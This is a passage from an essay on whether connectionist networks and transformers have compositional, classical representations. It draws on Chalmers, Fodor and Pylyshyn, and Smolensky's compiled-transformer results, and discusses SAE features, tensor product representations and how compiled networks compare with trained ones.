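Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objects that Fodor and Pylyshyn started from networks with one unit per concept and extended their conclusion to distributed networks with little further argument. Because they made no exception for networks that implement classical machines, their argument, if it worked, would prove that even those networks lack compositional representations, which everyone agrees is false. The argument could be limited to non-classical systems in general, but Chalmers objects that its main premise would then assume its conclusion. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* agrees that the argument fails but defends its conclusion against the proposed counterexamples.

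Chalmers attributes the mistake to the assumption that a network ties each concept to particular units. In a network that implements a Turing machine, a predicate occupies different squares of the tape at different times, so it can combine with different neighbours. Distributed representations can also shift with context. In a 1990 experiment, Chalmers trained a network to turn encodings of active sentences directly into encodings of passive ones, without first extracting the words.

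An SAE dictionary gives each feature one fixed direction, the kind of context-free pattern that Chalmers thought compositional networks had to avoid. But the same direction can occur at any token position, much as a symbol can occur on any square of a tape. An SAE that describes one position at a time can therefore make a transformer look more like Fodor and Pylyshyn's simplest networks than it is.

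### Whether implementation matters

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accept that connectionism is a theory of implementation but deny that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. Even if one can specify a program without mentioning the hardware, the hardware determines how fast the program runs and how it breaks down. For example, neurons are so slow that the brain may have time for only about a hundred consecutive steps in a process lasting less than a second. This limit would rule out adding two numbers by repeatedly subtracting 1 from the first and adding 1 to the second, which would take a million steps for a million plus a million.

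A transformer has a similar limit. A model with 50 blocks has 100 attention and MLP layers, so it performs about 100 consecutive steps for each token. It cannot finish the million-step procedure while processing one token, but it can spread a computation over many tokens by writing out intermediate results.

The implementation may also explain errors, such as the confusion between neighbouring pairs that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in long lists. We would expect this confusion if binding marks vary continuously, but a lookup rule gives no reason to expect it. If the implementation explains which mistakes a model makes, calling it "mere" implementation understates its importance.

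### Whether SAE features are tokened

To apply Fodor and McLaughlin's requirement to SAE features, one has to decide what it means to token a direction. It cannot be enough that the direction appears in a sum equal to the activation vector. For any direction d,

x = d + (x − d)

so every vector would token every direction.

Requiring the constituent's numbers to be visible in the vector is no better. If John = (2, 1) and Mary = (1, 3) again, but the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the table for "John loves Mary" is (2, 1; 1, 3), whose columns are John and Mary. Rotating the roles to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) changes the table to (0.4, 2.2; −1.8, 2.6), where neither vector is visible. A network that used the rotated roles, with its weights rotated to match, would give the same outputs as the original by equivalent steps, so it would be strange if only one of the two were classical.

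Recovery by an outside decoder is also too weak a test. Menon and colleagues' SAE recovered a count of missing expressions from a feature that the transformer did not appear to use. Fodor and McLaughlin worried that absent constituents could not be causes, so a better test is whether the network itself reads the direction. The best evidence would combine three results:

- Changing the feature within its normal range changes the output as its meaning predicts, while an equally large random change does not.
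- Particular attention heads or neurons respond to the direction, and blocking them removes the effect.
- The same heads or neurons respond to it in new combinations.

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) recounts an experiment that gives the first kind of evidence. Paul Soulos and others studied a recurrent network that translates commands into sequences of actions. They fitted a tensor product representation to the network's vector for "jump twice after run left". When they subtracted the contribution of "twice" and added that of "thrice", the network produced the actions for the new command. Further replacements could change the command to "walk thrice after look right". The network therefore responded to each word's contribution, even though the words were superposed in one vector. Feng and Steinhardt's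 swaps of binding marks provide comparable evidence for transformers.

A constituent must also be present whenever the whole is. Absorption can make an SAE feature fail this condition even where the network meets it. The "starts with S" feature was off for "short", but the activation vector still contained the direction for an initial "S".

The requirement is easier to meet across token positions, where each word has its own vector and therefore its own physical counterpart. It is harder to meet for phrases, because a phrase such as "loves Mary" has no position of its own, and any single vector that summarises the sentence raises the same problem as a tensor product.

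### A symbolic program compiled into a transformer

It is unclear how much of a classical machine trained networks contain, but one can build a network that contains a complete one. In a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Smolensky and colleagues compiled symbolic programs into the weights of a modified transformer. They can explain every connection because they designed the network.

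Templatic generation tests whether a network can infer a pattern from one example and apply it to new material. Suppose the example turns "B C V D E" into "D E V B C". Given "F G V J K L", the network should output "J K L V F G". It must infer that V is a fixed separator and that the strings on either side swap places, whatever their lengths. The symbols are meaningless, so knowledge of English does not help.

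The programs are production systems, which are lists of rules, each with a condition and an action. At every position, the network stores variables such as the symbol, the part of the prompt it belongs to and its slot in the pattern. Each variable has its own block of units, called a register, with one unit per possible value.

One layer carries out one rule. To test the rule's condition, the layer computes a query that lists the required values, and attention selects the leftmost position that matches all of them. A position that matches two of three required values scores 2/3 and gets no attention, whereas an ordinary attention head would usually give it some weight.

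The layer carries out the action by doubling the new value, adding it to the old one, and then setting the largest entry in the register to 1 and the others to 0. If the old value is (1, 0, 0) and the new one is (0, 0, 1), the sum is (1, 0, 2), which becomes (0, 0, 1). This removes the old value completely, so small errors cannot build up from layer to layer.

In the example, once the network has written J, one operation finds the earlier J and copies the K after it, much as a language model completes "Aunt Sally". After L, the network needs a more abstract operation that looks up which slot comes next in the example's answer, then fetches what fills that slot in the new question. The full program has 29 rules and therefore 29 layers.

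The rule language is also Turing universal, which means that it can express any computation a digital computer can perform. The proof translates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of instructions. Each position in the network serves as one square of the tape, and variables record its symbol, the machine's state and whether the reading head is there. Five rules carry out an instruction:

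- One writes the new symbol and changes the state.
- Two move the head, one to the left and the other to the right.
- One erases the old head mark.
- One copies the new state to every position.

The layers repeat until no rule applies. In another version, the instructions are in the prompt, and attention looks up the one that matches the current state and symbol. Five repeated layers are then enough to run any program.

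These results hold for a transformer without MLP layers, whose attention selects a single position and whose layers can repeat. At the end of each step, the network passes the whole final vector to the next position, whereas an ordinary language model passes on only the chosen token. Smolensky and colleagues stress in their journal abstract that the work is about what such networks can compute, not what they can learn.

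### Compiled and trained networks

The same team trained ordinary networks on the task, using examples with one, two or four strings to rearrange, each with one, two or four symbols. In training, the "new" symbols appeared only in exercises that involved copying a single symbol.

| Test | Compiled network | Small GPT-style transformer | Same design without MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar symbols and sizes | 100% | 99.97% | 99.89% |
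| New symbols | 100% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Strings of seven symbols | 100% | 69% | 71% |
| Seven strings | 100% | 22% | 33% |

The compiled network's rules compare symbols, whatever those symbols are, so new ones don't affect its performance. The trained networks had evidently tied the patterns to particular symbols, which is the kind of unsystematic behaviour Fodor and Pylyshyn expected of networks. Large language models did better because they had far broader training. In tests from September and October 2024, GPT-4 was the best of twelve models, completing 75 of 100 prompts correctly.

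In principle, the compiled network has a perfect dictionary. By default, its vectors have 3,936 entries, divided into 41 registers of 96 units, and each register has at most one active unit. A dictionary with one orthogonal feature per unit would reproduce every state exactly with at most 41 active features. The features would stand for items such as "second slot", and the network's rules would operate on them directly. They would be symbols in a classical machine, although most would not be everyday concepts.

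Smolensky and colleagues expect trained models to be less tidy. The transformers they trained had far fewer than 29 layers, so they could not have given each rule its own layer. Researchers can instead look for a subspace in which all the symbols of one constituent share the same component. Smolensky and colleagues regard Feng and Steinhardt's binding marks as an example that corresponds directly to their own labels for parts of the prompt. The attention heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama 3 70B do roughly the same kind of matching and copying as the compiled rules.

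### Exact and approximate implementation

If a trained transformer implemented a symbolic program exactly, Fodor and Pylyshyn would be right about that transformer and Smolensky would be wrong. Smolensky's 1988 paper rejects hypothesis 10, the view that connectionist models merely implement symbolic programs that describe their behaviour exactly and completely. The compiled network does not count against Smolensky in this way, because nobody denied that people could build such a network by hand.

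Smolensky predicted approximate implementation, but classicists can accept it too if the deviations resemble noise in the hardware. Fodor and Pylyshyn suggested that imprecise behaviour could arise when exact rules interact with continuously varying properties of the implementation. Chater and Oaksford object that this gives up the independence of the cognitive level, because predicting which rule will apply then requires knowledge of the hardware. Such a network would not be an implementation by Guarini's definition.

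Smolensky and colleagues are more conciliatory in their 2024 paper. They would see symbolic theory as vindicated if trained language models turned out to use mechanisms like the compiled ones. They would also credit neural networks with learning symbolic structure from data, which they say purely symbolic systems have yet to do.

A model's errors can help show whether it has learned a noisy rule or no rule at all. Noise should cause occasional errors whatever the symbols, but the small GPT-style transformer's accuracy fell from 99.97% to 0.7% when the symbols changed, so it had not learned even a noisy version of the general rule. The models that confuse neighbouring pairs in a long list are closer to having a general rule, because their mechanisms work for many different words. However, their errors depend on how close together the pairs are, which plays no part in the symbolic rule. A classicist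 could attribute these errors to a memory limit, as psychologists do with many human mistakes, but each added limit of this kind makes the prediction depend more on the implementation and less on the rule.
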